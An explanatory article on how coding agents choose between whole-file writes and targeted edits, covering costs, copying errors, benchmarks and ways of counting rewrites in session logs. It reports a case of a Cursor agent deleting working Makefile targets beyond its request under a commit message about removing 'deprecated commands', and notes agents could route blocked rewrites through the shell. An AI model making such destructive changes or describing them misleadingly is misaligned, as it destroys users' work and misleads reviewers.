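# Whole-File Writes and Targeted Edits: How Coding Agents Choose Between File Tools and How the Choice Is Tested

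## What file tools a coding agent has and what counts as a wrong choice

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by calling tools in a loop and reading their results. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent inside the code editor Cursor. A developer types a request, such as raising a timeout to 60 seconds, and the agent searches the project, reads the relevant files, changes them and may run the tests. The agent usually has more than one way to change a file. It can send a small edit that gives the old text and the new text, or it can send the whole file again with the change included. Both methods can produce the same file, but they fail in different ways. An agent that sends a long file again to change two lines can lose other lines without any error message.

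### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, it uses a tool by emitting a tool call, which is a structured request made of a tool name and a set of arguments. A second program, the harness, offers the model the tools, runs the calls and returns the results.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI built the cycle for Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions and the user's request and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user, which ends the cycle, or a tool call. The harness runs the tool call, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. A single request can take hundreds of calls. Each new prompt begins with the entire previous one, so the contents of a file the agent read early on stay in the prompt as they were when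 the agent read it. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

Not every coding agent works this way. Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source agents for *Inside the Scaffold* and found seven built mainly on this plain loop. Others run in fixed phases or search through a tree of alternative attempts, and one of them, Aider, gives the model no tools to call. The model can choose a file tool only in agents that let it pick its own calls, and by Rombaut's count nine of the 13 leave those calls fully to the model.

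### What the model sees when it chooses

Every pass through the loop contains a decision point, where the model must choose its next tool call. It chooses based on text that includes the system prompt, which is the standing instructions that the harness places before the conversation, and a list of tools. Anthropic's *Define tools* gives the main parts of each entry in that list as a name, a description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema, which is the formal list of the arguments with their names and types. Anthropic's servers join these entries and the developer's system prompt into one long text, with the tools before the developer's instructions.

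The rest is the conversation so far. In Codex, according to Bolin, it opens with a message about file permissions and network access, then any standing instructions from the user's configuration, then a note of the working directory and shell type. The user's request comes next, followed by a growing record of tool calls and their outputs.

Anthropic states that the model receives a tool's schema and results but never its implementation. The model therefore cannot check the code to see whether a tool will overwrite an existing file without warning. It can rely only on the tool's description, earlier results in the same session and its training. Training matters more for some tools than for others. Anthropic's text editor tool and OpenAI's patch tool need no schema from the developer because the companies trained their models on those exact formats.

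### One change, four calls

Suppose a project contains this file, `client.py`, and the user asks for a timeout of 60 seconds and five retries:

```python
import requests

TIMEOUT = 30
RETRIES = 3

def fetch(url):
    for attempt in range(RETRIES):
        try:
            return requests.get(url, timeout=TIMEOUT)
        except requests.Timeout:
            continue
    raise RuntimeError('no answer')
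```

Two of the twelve lines must change. Tool and argument names vary between products, so the write and edit calls below use generic ones.

A write tool takes a path and the complete contents, and creates the file or replaces all of it:

```json
{
  "name": "write",
  "arguments": {
    "path": "client.py",
    "content": "import requests\n\nTIMEOUT = 60\nRETRIES = 5\n\ndef fetch(url):\n    for attempt in range(RETRIES):\n        try:\n            return requests.get(url, timeout=TIMEOUT)\n        except requests.Timeout:\n            continue\n    raise RuntimeError('no answer')\n"
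  }
}
```

Anthropic's *Tools reference*, the manual for the tools in Claude Code, states that its Write tool does not append or merge. Anything missing from the `content` argument is lost from the file. Here the model has to reproduce ten lines it wasn't asked to change, and if it drops the last one, the call still succeeds.

An edit tool changes a named part of an existing file, usually by replacing an exact piece of text:

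```json
{
  "name": "edit",
  "arguments": {
    "path": "client.py",
    "old_string": "TIMEOUT = 30\nRETRIES = 3",
    "new_string": "TIMEOUT = 60\nRETRIES = 5"
  }
}
```

In Claude Code, the old text must match the file character for character, so one wrong space makes the edit fail. It must also occur exactly once, unless the model sets `replace_all` to change every occurrence. Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, which documents a similar tool for developers who build their own harness, recommends an error message for each failure. For multiple matches, the message includes the number of matches and a request for more surrounding text. The model therefore gets an error if it miscopies the old text, and any mistake in the new text can damage only the lines it replaces.

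A patch tool takes a list of removed and added lines. In the format of OpenAI's *Apply Patch* the same change looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "apply_patch_call",
  "operation": {
    "type": "update_file",
    "path": "client.py",
    "diff": "@@\n-TIMEOUT = 30\n-RETRIES = 3\n+TIMEOUT = 60\n+RETRIES = 5\n \n def fetch(url):"
  }
}
```

A minus sign marks a line to remove and a plus sign marks a line to add. A leading space marks a context line that stays, according to the documentation of OpenRouter, a model-access service. Rombaut classifies this tool as string replacement, although OpenAI documents it as a diff. The two methods are similar in practice, since the patches in OpenAI's example also use quoted text rather than line numbers to locate an edit.

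Lastly, almost every agent can run shell commands, and a shell command can change a file:

```json
{
  "name": "shell",
  "arguments": {
    "command": "sed -i -e 's/^TIMEOUT = 30/TIMEOUT = 60/' -e 's/^RETRIES = 3/RETRIES = 5/' client.py",
    "workdir": "/home/ana/project"
  }
}
```

The program `sed` replaces text that matches a pattern, and its `-i` option saves the result to the same file. If nothing matches, `sed` still exits without an error, so the model gets no sign that its edit had no effect.

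In a twelve-line file, the calls differ little in size. In a 400-line file, the write call would carry all 400 lines, while the edit call would still carry four.

### Five errors

Creating a new file requires a whole-file write, and a request to rewrite a file from top to bottom may justify one. For partial changes to an existing file, Anthropic has Claude use Edit, and OpenAI advises developers to steer the model towards small diffs and away from big rewrites, according to their documentation. Whether a tool call is wrong depends on the task and the call's arguments as well as the tool.

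The obvious automatic check looks only at the tool's name. A strict version accepts only `edit`, while a lenient version rejects only `write`. The table applies both versions to five possible errors on the timeout request.

| Error | Example | Accept only `edit` | Reject only `write` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | `write` to `client.py` with all twelve lines | Catches it | Catches it |
| Right tool, wrong path | `edit` on `legacy/client.py` | Misses it | Misses it |
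| Edit that spans most of the file | `edit` on `client.py` with all twelve lines as the old text | Misses it | Misses it |
| Shell command that bypasses the file tools | `sed -i` on `client.py` | Catches it, along with harmless shell commands | Misses it |
| New file in place of a change | `write` to `client_v2.py` | Catches it, but cannot tell it from an overwrite | Catches it, but cannot tell it from an overwrite |

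An agent can easily choose the wrong path in a real project, which often holds near copies of a file, such as an old version in a legacy folder, a sample for the tests, or a copy that the build process generates. If the two settings also appear exactly once in the copy, the edit goes through and the harness correctly reports success, but the program still waits 30 seconds because the file it uses hasn't changed.

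An edit that spans most of the file is in effect a whole-file write. Anthropic lists three checks for an edit in Claude Code: whether the model has read the file (a requirement that newer models can often skip), whether the old text matches, and whether it is unique. None of them limits how much of the file the old text may cover. Longer passages are more likely to pass the uniqueness check, and the documented fix for an ambiguous match is to include more surrounding text or replace every occurrence. A few extra lines of context are reasonable, but if the old text is all twelve lines of a twelve-line file, the model has to write the whole file again, and the match check only confirms text that the edit is replacing. A patch can also rewrite a whole file by removing every line and adding new ones.

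All such cases are overbroad changes, meaning that they replace or remove more of a file than the task called for, whichever tool is used. Even a very short edit can be overbroad. For example, an edit that replaces `3` with `5` with `replace_all` switched on would also turn the timeout of 30 into 50.

Shell calls are also hard to judge, because an agent uses the same tool to run tests, list folders and read files, and only the command string shows whether a file changed. The strict check would reject a shell call that just displays `client.py`, which is often a sensible step before an edit. Anthropic counts several viewing commands as a valid reading of the file, including `sed -n` with a range of lines. The similar command `sed -i` rewrites the file. A shell edit isn't a bypass if the agent has no file tools, as with mini-swe-agent in Rombaut's study, which has only a shell.

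Creating a new file when the task calls for changing an existing one is a wrong choice because the existing file stays unchanged. If the agent puts the new settings in `client_v2.py` and no other file imports it, the program runs exactly as before. Reviewing for lost lines or checking for overwritten files won't reveal the mistake, because there are none. The mistake shows up as a new path in a task that called for no new file.

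In some products, the tool name is even less informative. Anthropic's text editor tool uses one name, `str_replace_based_edit_tool`, for viewing, replacing, inserting and creating, and a `command` argument specifies which. OpenAI's `apply_patch` similarly covers creation, update and deletion. With a combined tool, every error in the table except the shell command is a call with the right tool name. Even the `create` command is ambiguous, because what happens when the file already exists depends on the harness. OpenAI's sample code opens the new file in a mode that fails if the file exists, which prevents accidental overwrites through file creation.

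### The Makefile case

In *AI replaces entire file instead of editing it* (2026), a post on Cursor's forum, a user called HEMgreen described an overbroad change to a Makefile, a list of named shortcuts, or targets, that developers run with the command `make`. According to the post, a commit (a saved set of changes) by the Cursor agent on 15 June 2026 cut the file from about 110 lines to about 31. The user expected the agent to add new targets for database migrations next to the old ones, but it replaced the old ones, including those for installing, building, testing and deploying the project and for running a local Redis database. The user says that the old targets all still worked and that nobody had asked for their removal.

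The loss was easy to miss in review because the commit touched about 62 files, most of them for unrelated feature work. The commit message mentioned streamlining and removing "deprecated commands", so a reviewer who noticed the missing lines would take them for deliberate cleanup. The shortened Makefile was also still valid, so the new migration commands could work while `make deploy` failed. The repair meant restoring the old contents by hand and merging the new targets into them.

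This is one user's unconfirmed report. The user was unsure which of two models had done the work, and declined a request on the forum to reproduce the problem and provide the request ID that would have let Cursor investigate. The post does not include the instruction given to the agent, so readers cannot check the user's claim that it did not invite a cleanup. The post also does not show the tool call. The user describes a full replacement, but a write call, an edit with the entire Makefile as its old text, or a shell command could have left the same 31 lines.

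## Deciding when a targeted edit or a whole-file write is right

To score a tool choice, a tester needs a rule for which tool is right, set before the model answers. A targeted edit is right if the file already exists and the task leaves most of its text unchanged. A whole-file write is right if the file does not exist yet, if the user asks the agent to overwrite it, or if little of the old text will survive the task. Either tool is acceptable for tasks that fall in between, which are mostly changes to short files and changes scattered throughout a long one. If a test marks one of the tools wrong on these tasks, it measures only the tester's preference.

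The rule is based on how many resources each call uses, how often it fails and what it can destroy. Resource use gives the clearest limits, but the rule favours edits even when both options use similar resources, because of the risk of damage.

### Cost

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Providers charge more for output tokens than for input tokens, and a model produces its output one token at a time, so longer output costs more and takes longer.

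Suppose a file has N tokens and a task calls for k separate changes of c tokens each. An edit call contains the old text, the new text and an overhead of h tokens for the tool name, the path and the argument names, which makes 2c + h. Some edits fail, usually because the old text does not match the file exactly. If a share f of the calls fails and the model repeats each failed call until it works, a change takes 1/(1 − f) calls on average. Edits are then cheaper than a rewrite when

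k(2c + h) / (1 − f) < N

Suppose a file has 4,000 tokens, or about 400 lines, and each edit uses 40 tokens for the old text, 40 for the new text and 60 for overhead, or 140 in total. If every edit works, 28 edits use 3,920 tokens, which is still fewer than rewriting the file, while 29 use 4,060. If one edit in five fails, each change uses 175 tokens on average, including retries, and the limit drops to 22 changes.

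A failure rate of one in five is realistic for some models. *SWE-Edit* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with Anthropic's find-and-replace tool and measured how often their edits had format errors. The rate was 6.6% for GPT-5, 18.0% for MiniMax-M2.1, 20.4% for GLM-4.7 and 24.4% for Kimi K2. At those rates, the limit in the example above is 26 edits for GPT-5 and 21 for Kimi K2. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may fail less often.

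A single edit also uses more tokens than a whole-file write when it replaces more than about half the file with text of equal length, because it has to include both the old text and the new. Large deletions use many tokens too, since the model has to quote everything it removes. Cutting 300 of the 400 lines takes about 3,000 tokens as an edit, while a write needs only the 1,000 tokens that remain.

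The formula assumes one call per change, although changes a few lines apart can share an edit and some tools accept several edits at once. It counts a failed call the same as a successful one, although a retry often quotes more context or follows another read of the file. It also omits the overhead of the write call. Including that overhead would raise the limit from 22 to 23.

The most important simplification here is treating input as free. An agent resends the whole conversation on every pass through its loop. Suppose the conversation has 50,000 tokens and the provider charges one fiftieth of the output price for input it has already processed (both figures are illustrative). Resending the conversation then costs as much as 1,000 output tokens per pass. Including that, an edit in its own pass costs as much as 1,140 output tokens and a rewrite as much as 5,000, so even if no edit fails,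 edits are cheaper only for up to four changes. If the model sends all its edits in one response, they share a single pass and the limit returns to 28. A tester comparing the cost of the two tools therefore has to count passes as well as changes.

Longer outputs also take longer to generate. In *Copy-as-Decode*, Liu (2026) measured about 24 milliseconds per output token for a seven-billion-parameter model on a single GPU. At that speed, the rewrite takes 96 seconds and one edit takes 3.4 seconds. Commercial services may well run faster, but a rewrite will still take many times as long as a small edit.

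Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, turned the rule of choosing the shorter output into a training method called AdaEdit. For each code change in their training data, they counted the tokens in the complete new code and in a diff, which lists the changed passages, and trained the model to produce whichever was shorter. In their main training set, the complete code was shorter in 76% to 81% of cases, depending on the diff format. However, the code in their training sets was short, averaging about 110 to 210 tokens before the change, or about a function or two.

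The savings appear in longer code. On 80 benchmark tasks with more than 300 tokens of code, a model that chose between complete code and function-sized diffs used 26% fewer output tokens than one that always wrote complete code, and it solved about as many tasks (40.7% against 39.8%). A variant with smaller, line-based diffs used 33% fewer tokens but solved only 33.0% of the tasks.

Models do not reliably make this choice without training. Cheng and colleagues told GPT-5 to pick the format with fewer tokens and showed it one example of their diff format. It picked correctly in 56.5% of cases, compared with 91.0% for a much smaller model trained with AdaEdit. The diff format was new to GPT-5, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, testers can't assume that a strong model's choice is correct.

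### Damage to unchanged lines

A rewrite puts every line of the file at risk of an unintended change, which is a stronger argument for targeted edits than price. At an illustrative $25 per million output tokens, a rewrite of 4,000 tokens costs ten cents, so price alone would seldom make a rewrite the wrong choice.

Most of a rewrite is copied text. In the three sets of edits that Liu examined, whole lines copied from the input made up 74% to 98% of the tokens in the correct output. The model generates those tokens the same way it generates new ones, and nothing forces them to match the original.

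Suppose a model has a 0.01% chance of miscopying each line, independently of the other lines. It then copies a 400-line file correctly with probability 0.9999^400, or 96.1%, so about 3.9% of rewrites damage at least one line. The 0.01% rate is illustrative, and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.001% per line, 0.4% of rewrites damage at least one line, and at 0.1%, 33% do. File length also matters. At 0.01% per line, errors occur in 0.4% of 40-line rewrites and 18% of 2,000-line rewrites.

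The nearest measurement comes from *Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the research arm of JetBrains. It contains 1,000 real changes to single files in five programming languages, and nearly all the files have between 40 and 1,000 lines. One of its tasks gives the model the old file and the exact change and asks for the complete new file, so the model only has to copy the file and apply the change.

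The best model on this task, Claude Sonnet 4, got 97% of the files exactly right, ignoring blank lines. If every failure were a single copying error in a 150-line file, the error rate would be about 0.02% per line, twice the illustrative rate. Some failures probably come from misreading the change, so the true rate of copying errors is probably lower. The models were also tested without step-by-step reasoning, and current models may copy better.

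Models sometimes replace code with a placeholder comment. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes a test for this on 89 refactoring tasks in fairly large files. With a search-and-replace format, GPT-4 Turbo wrote placeholders such as "…include original method body…" in 12 of the tasks. The test did not cover whole-file output, where saving a placeholder would delete the method it stands for. The figure is also old, since GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023.

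Edits can also damage a file without causing an error. When Diff-XYZ had models write diffs in the standard format of programming tools, 11% of Claude Sonnet 4's diffs did not apply, and another 4% applied but produced the wrong file. A harness can report a diff that does not apply, so the model can try again, but it gets no error for the other 4%. The same model also got 4% of whole files wrong when it worked from diffs in that format. The main argument for edits is therefore that they limit how far damage can spread. A bad edit with a narrow match damages the passage it replaces, where a reviewer is already looking, while a bad rewrite can damage any line in the file.

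### Changes by another writer

A whole-file write can overwrite changes made after the agent read the file, even if the agent copies every line accurately. Suppose an agent reads `client.py` and then moves on to other files. Meanwhile, the developer changes the error message from "no answer" to "server did not respond" and saves. When the agent writes the whole file with the new timeout, it copies the other lines from the version in its conversation, which still has the old message, so the write erases the developer's change. Programmers call this a lost update. The other change could also come from a second agent, a formatter that runs on every save, or a command the agent itself started.

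A targeted edit usually avoids the loss because the harness applies it to the current file on disk. The harness finds the two settings, replaces them and leaves the new message alone. If the developer had changed the timeout instead, the old text would no longer match and the edit would fail. That failure is useful because it shows that the model's copy is out of date.

A targeted edit can still overwrite another program's changes, because the harness has to read the file, change it and save it, and the other program could save its own version in between. That gap is normally a fraction of a second, while a rewrite may rely on a copy that the agent read many minutes earlier. Two successful edits can also conflict in ways that break the program. If the developer renames `RETRIES` throughout the file and the agent has just added a line that uses the old name, neither change overwrites the other,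 but the code fails when it runs.

A whole-file write can erase changes made since the agent read the file, however accurately the agent copies the text it read. This risk depends on how long ago the agent read the file and who else is working on it, so it can outweigh the risk of copying errors in a short file that several people or agents share. A harness can refuse a write if the file has changed since the model read it. Without such a check, an edit is the safer choice for any shared file.

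### How reliably models produce each format

In 2023 the evidence favoured whole-file writes. Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks* reports a test on 133 Python exercises, each with instructions, a file of unfinished functions and unit tests. The model had to return the missing code in either a complete file or a list of original and updated passages, and each format was tested as ordinary text and as a structured function call. If the unit tests failed, the model received the errors and got a second attempt.

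Every model tested was most reliable when it returned complete files in ordinary text. The February version of GPT-3.5 completed 46% of the exercises on the first attempt when it returned whole files, and 30% when it returned only the passages to change. The June versions completed 39% and about 19%. GPT-4 did about as well with either format, but returning whole files was slower and more expensive. Aider therefore kept whole files for GPT-3.5 and used passages for GPT-4.

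The exercises gave whole-file writes an advantage because most needed only a few dozen lines of code, and repeating a short file adds little output. GPT-3.5 also often misused the passage format by putting the entire old file in one half and the entire new file in the other. An edit like that is twice as long as a rewrite and doesn't protect any of the file from accidental changes.

Two years later the gap had almost closed for the strongest models. Diff-XYZ allows a rough comparison because it tests both whole-file writing and edit writing on the same 1,000 changes. In the whole-file task, the model receives the old file and a search-and-replace edit, and writes the new file. In the edit task, it receives the old and new files and writes the search-and-replace edit that turns the old file into the new one. The table gives the share of cases in which the resulting file was exactly right.

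| Model | Writes the whole new file | Writes the edit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 92% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 75% | 28% |

The two tasks differ, so a gap of one or two points means little. But the larger gaps fit Aider's experience with GPT-3.5 that weaker models are much worse at writing a correct edit than at repeating a file. A tester of a small model should expect this and may want to accept more rewrites, at least in files of moderate length.

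The edit format also matters. GPT-4.1 scored 95% with search-and-replace but 81% with standard diffs, and Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 94% to 82%. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that search-and-replace is easier because each replacement is independent, with no line numbers or line counts that must match the rest of the patch. They also warn that the tasks are simplified and do not predict results in a real product. For example, the model already has the correct new file when it writes the edit, while a coding agent must also work out what to change.

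### How much an edit may include

The evidence does not support testing for the smallest possible edit. Aider asks models to replace coherent blocks, such as a whole function, even when only a few lines change. Without that instruction, edits failed or produced invalid code 30% to 50% more often. One explanation in the article is that it is easier for a model to write the complete old and new versions of a block than to interleave old and new lines.

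Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern after training a 7-billion-parameter model on each format separately. The model solved an average of 45.7% of tasks with edits that had only enough context to be unique, and 54.4% with edits that had at least three lines of context on either side. With edits that covered whole functions, it solved 57.3%, about the same as the 57.1% it solved by writing complete files.

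In a 400-line file, replacing a whole 15-line function to change two of its lines is a sound choice. The edit uses more tokens than the minimum and risks unintended changes to 13 extra lines, but it cannot alter the other 385. An edit is too broad when it includes functions that the task does not concern, and token use sets an upper limit at about half the file.

### An editor that chooses its own format

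Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, let a model choose between a targeted edit and a whole-file write for each change, and measured the effect on real programming tasks. The main agent plans the solution but never writes edits. To read code, it sends a file path and a question to a second model, the Viewer, which returns only the relevant lines. To change code, it sends a path and a plain English instruction to a third model, the Editor. The Editor receives the file and the instruction without the rest of the conversation, and returns search-and-replace blocks. If it leaves the search part empty, the harness replaces the whole file.

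The main experiment used GPT-5 as the agent and the smaller GPT-5 mini for the other two roles. The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, 500 real GitHub issues where a solution counts if it passes the project's tests. The baseline was a single agent with Anthropic's find-and-replace tool. Each row in the table averages three runs.

| Configuration | Issues resolved | Total cost | Edits without format errors |
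|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 69.9% | $243.7 | 93.4% |
| With Viewer only | 70.3% | $225.0 | 94.3% |
| With Editor only | 71.3% | $268.3 | 96.1% |
| With both | 72.0% | $200.1 | 96.9% |

The full system resolved 2.1 percentage points more issues than the single agent, or about ten more out of 500, and cost 17.9% less. Most of the saving came from the Viewer rather than the choice of format, because the Viewer returned on average about 40% of the text the agent requested, leaving the expensive main model less to read. The Editor on its own raised the cost, because the main agent read more code before writing its instructions.

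The four configurations also can't show how much the choice of format contributed to the extra issues resolved, because GPT-5 mini was free to choose in every run with an Editor, and no run restricted it to find-and-replace. The model chose based on its prompt alone, without special training.

A separate experiment by Zhang and colleagues did isolate the choice. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as the Editor on 2,800 changes submitted for review in GitHub pull requests. GPT-4.1 had written an English instruction for each change. At every training step, the model produced eight answers to each of 32 instructions. The training method, GRPO, compares the answers to the same instruction and makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

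An answer scored well if the resulting file matched the real one after a program removed all comments and reduced each run of spaces and line breaks to a single space. The answer's length did not affect the score. The model therefore learned to rewrite a file when a rewrite was more likely to be correct, whereas AdaEdit trains a model to rewrite when that is shorter. Both are reasonable meanings of "the right format", but they can lead to different choices when a long file needs a complicated change.

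The scoring rule is also poor at detecting lost text. A rewrite could drop every comment and docstring in the file, or break the indentation of a Python program, and still get a full score. The paper calls the score an imperfect proxy. A test for overbroad changes should compare the files without the scoring rule's clean-up step.

Each run of SWE-bench costs about $200, so the researchers compared editors on PR-Edit, a benchmark of 500 further changes they had held out. PR-Edit checks whether an answer has a valid format, whether GPT-4.1 judges it equivalent to the real change, and whether it matches the real file under the scoring rule above. Training raised the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that GPT-4.1 judged equivalent from 56.0% to 68.4%, slightly above the 66.4% for GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model.

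According to the paper, PR-Edit ranks four editors in the same order as SWE-bench does, but the paper's figures show one pair reversed. The trained Qwen3-8B beats GPT-5 nano on PR-Edit but resolves 69.9% of SWE-bench issues, against 70.0% for GPT-5 nano. The difference is tiny, and PR-Edit still separates weak editors from strong ones.

For the comparison that matters here, the researchers also trained a version that could only find and replace. Both versions worked as the Editor in the full system:

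| Qwen3-8B as Editor | PR-Edit | Issues resolved | Cost | Edits without format errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.0% | 68.5% | $231.7 | 68.6% |
| Trained, find-and-replace only | 67.0% | 69.4% | $244.7 | 80.2% |
| Trained, free to choose | 68.4% | 69.9% | $215.9 | 81.1% |

Free choice raised the share of issues resolved by half a percentage point, which is two or three issues out of 500. This gain could be chance, because the standard deviation between runs of the same configuration reached 1.6 points in the main experiment. The 11.8% drop in cost is more substantial, though cost also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of $16.8 for the full system with GPT-5 mini.

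The table also shows that most of the improvement behind the paper's largest claim for training came from learning to write valid edits. The share of edits without format errors rose by 12.5 points, which the paper presents as evidence that a small model can learn to choose its format. The version that could only find and replace gained 11.6 points, so the choice of format added less than one point.

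On this evidence, an agent gains a little from having both methods available and probably saves money. The experiment is weaker evidence of how well a coding agent chooses in the middle of a long session, because the Editor worked from one file and one clear instruction, while a coding agent's prompt still contains everything else it has read.

### The right tool for each situation

The table applies the rule to six common situations. The limits on length and number of changes come from the worked example, so a tester should recalculate them for the files and tools in use.

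| Situation | Right tool | Reason and limits |
|---|---|---|
| New file | Write | There is no old text to match or lose. |
| Small fix in a long file | Edit | A rewrite costs many times more and puts every other line at risk. |
| Many scattered changes in a long file | Either | Edits are cheaper up to 28 changes in one response, but only up to about four if each needs its own pass. |
| Full restructuring | Write | Edits would send most of the file twice. If about half the text or more stays the same, either is acceptable. |
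| Short file | Either | Below about 15 lines the costs are similar and copying errors are rare. An edit is safer if someone else may be changing the file. |
| Explicit request to overwrite | Write | The user has accepted the loss of the old contents. |

Some scattered changes can be made with a single targeted edit. If a task requires renaming one variable in 30 places, an edit that replaces every occurrence takes about as much work as one small fix. A whole-file write is hard to justify here unless the name also occurs inside other words.

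An explicit request justifies a whole-file write only if it covers the whole file, as "Replace the contents of `config.yaml` with this" does. "Clean up the Makefile" is not enough, because it leaves open which targets to remove, and the safe reading is to keep those that still work. "Rewrite the `fetch` function" permits the agent to replace only that function.

A product's instructions can rule out choices that the table allows. Claude Code's instruction to use Edit for partial changes, for example, makes no exception for short files. An agent that rewrites all twelve lines of `client.py` to change the timeout breaks that instruction, even though the rewrite is short and will almost certainly be correct. Without such an instruction, the same call is acceptable. The 400-line version of the file is therefore better for a test that should have a clear answer in any product.

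## Finding whole-file writes in session records

A team that suspects its agent of rewriting files should count the rewrites before it changes any tools or instructions, or it won't know later whether a fix worked. The data usually exists already. According to Willison (2025), Claude Code stores full session logs on the user's machine in `~/.claude/projects/`, with one JSON record per line. Codex keeps similar logs, and both include the arguments and result of each tool call.

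The useful number is the write share, the fraction of changes to existing files in which a write call replaced the file.

### From a log to a write share

The count takes five steps:

1. Collect every tool call in order, with its arguments and result. Include the logs of subagents, the extra agents that a main agent starts for part of its work.
2. Keep the write, edit and patch calls that succeeded. A failed one usually changed nothing.
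3. Separate new files from existing ones. A file already existed if the agent had read or changed it earlier in the session, or if the project's version history contains it at that point.
4. Find the shell commands that changed files, and separate new files from existing ones here too.
5. Divide the writes to existing files by all changes to existing files, including those made through the shell.

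The fourth step is the hardest. A script can search the commands for `sed -i`, for a `>` that sends output to a file, and for programs such as `mv`, `cp` and `git restore`. But it will miss a command like `python fix.py`, which may change 20 files without naming any of them. For new sessions, a team can instead compare the project's files before and after each shell call. The team should check failed commands the same way, because a command can change a file and then fail at a later step.

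Suppose a week of sessions contains 200 file changes:

| Tool | New files | Existing files | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Write | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Shell | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The write share is 15 out of 150, or 10%. A script that includes new files in the count gets 60 out of 200, or 30%, and makes the problem look three times as large. Its figure also rises when the agent creates more new files, even if the agent treats existing files exactly as before. If the team starts a new module the next week and the agent creates 100 more files with the write tool, the script's figure rises to 160 out of 300, or 53%, while the correct share is still 10%.

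Leaving out the shell distorts the figure less here, since 15 out of 135 is 11%. The omission matters more after a fix. Suppose that three of the shell commands replaced a whole file, so that 18 of the 150 changes, or 12%, were whole-file replacements. If the team now blocks the write tool on existing files and the agent does the same 15 rewrites through the shell, the write share falls to zero, but the agent still makes 18 whole-file replacements. A team should therefore track both the write share and the share of whole-file replacements made with any tool.

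Some of the 15 writes may be correct, for example because the user asked for a rewrite or the file had only ten lines. Someone has to read them to find out. It also helps to note which session each write came from. If the agent created a draft and then rewrote it ten times in one session, those ten writes count as writes to an existing file, but they put little of anyone else's work at risk.

### What tool names show in real sessions

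Zhu, Jacob and colleagues published records of 4,265 real sessions in *TraceLab*. The sessions come from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex for their daily work between September 2025 and June 2026, and they contain 432,510 tool calls. In Claude Code, 47.0% of the calls went to the shell tool, 22.8% to Read, 13.0% to Edit and 2.7% to Write. In Codex, 86.3% of the calls ran shell commands or sent input to commands already running, and 8.3% used the patch tool.

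These figures give a rough ceiling for how often the write tool is used on existing files. The Claude Code sessions include 3,847 Write calls and 18,458 Edit calls, so Write made up 17% of the total. If three in four of those writes created new files, as in the invented log, the share for existing files would be 5%. The actual share can't be calculated from the public data, because Zhu and colleagues removed the text of the tool calls to protect the developers' privacy and kept only its length. Rhizome Lab's *Claude Code Session Log Analysis* lists 253 Write calls and 990 Edit calls for one project, or 20% writes, but it doesn't separate new files from existing ones either.

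Counting whole-file writes in Codex records also requires checking the operation inside each `apply_patch` call, because the tool name is the same whether the call creates a file or changes one.

A count of file tools could also miss many changes made through the shell. Claude Code's shell tool ran 66,983 times in these sessions. Most of those calls probably ran tests, searched or displayed files, but if one in 20 changed an existing file, that would add about 3,350 changes, nearly as many as there were Write calls.

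### A reported rise in whole-file writes

On 2 April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip maker AMD, filed issue 42796 in Claude Code's GitHub repository. In the title, she called the product unusable for complex engineering since its February updates, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* quotes her as writing that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences.

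The data behind the issue is narrower than that. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the analysis to Ben Vanik, who published it under his GitHub name, benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. The analysis covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from four projects between 30 January and 1 April 2026. Vanik describes the data as his own, and the prompt counts cover a single user, so the logs appear to come from one engineer rather than a team. Claude Opus 4.6 analysed the logs and wrote the text.

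The analysis divides the two months into periods and reports a clear shift in how the agent worked:

| Period | Reads per edit | Edits to a file not recently read | Writes as a share of "mutations" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | 4.9% |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | Not given |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | 10.0% |
| 24 March to 1 April | Not given | Not given | 11.1% |

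Reads per edit is the number of Read calls divided by Edit calls. The ratio doesn't match reads to the files the agent edited, and it leaves out files the agent read through the shell. A low value isn't necessarily a bad sign. In the Claude Code sessions of Zhu and colleagues, the ratio is about 1.8, which is lower than in the period Vanik calls degraded.

The next column is better evidence because it shows whether the agent had read each file before editing it. However, the analysis does not define how recent a read had to be, so a file that the agent read an hour earlier may count as unread.

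The write share is the least fully explained figure. The text does not define "mutations", separate new files from existing ones or mention changes made through the shell. If mutations are Edit and Write calls combined, the other figures can be used to estimate the counts behind the percentages. In the first period, 72 edits made up 6.2% of all edits, which implies about 1,160 edits and about 60 writes. The same method gives about 14,900 edits and 1,660 writes for the period from 8 to 23 March.

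If writes had stayed at their earlier share of 4.9%, there would have been about 770 of them alongside those 14,900 edits. The rise is therefore roughly 890 extra writes in 16 days, or 56 a day. New files could account for all of them. In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a compiler project. In early March he increased this to between five and ten or more sessions across ten projects, including a new system for coordinating many agents. Such work creates a lot of files. Vanik presents the rise as evidence that the model increasingly rewrote whole files instead of making precise edits, but the published count includes both rewrites and new files. Someone with the original logs could separate the two, because the logs contain the path of every write.

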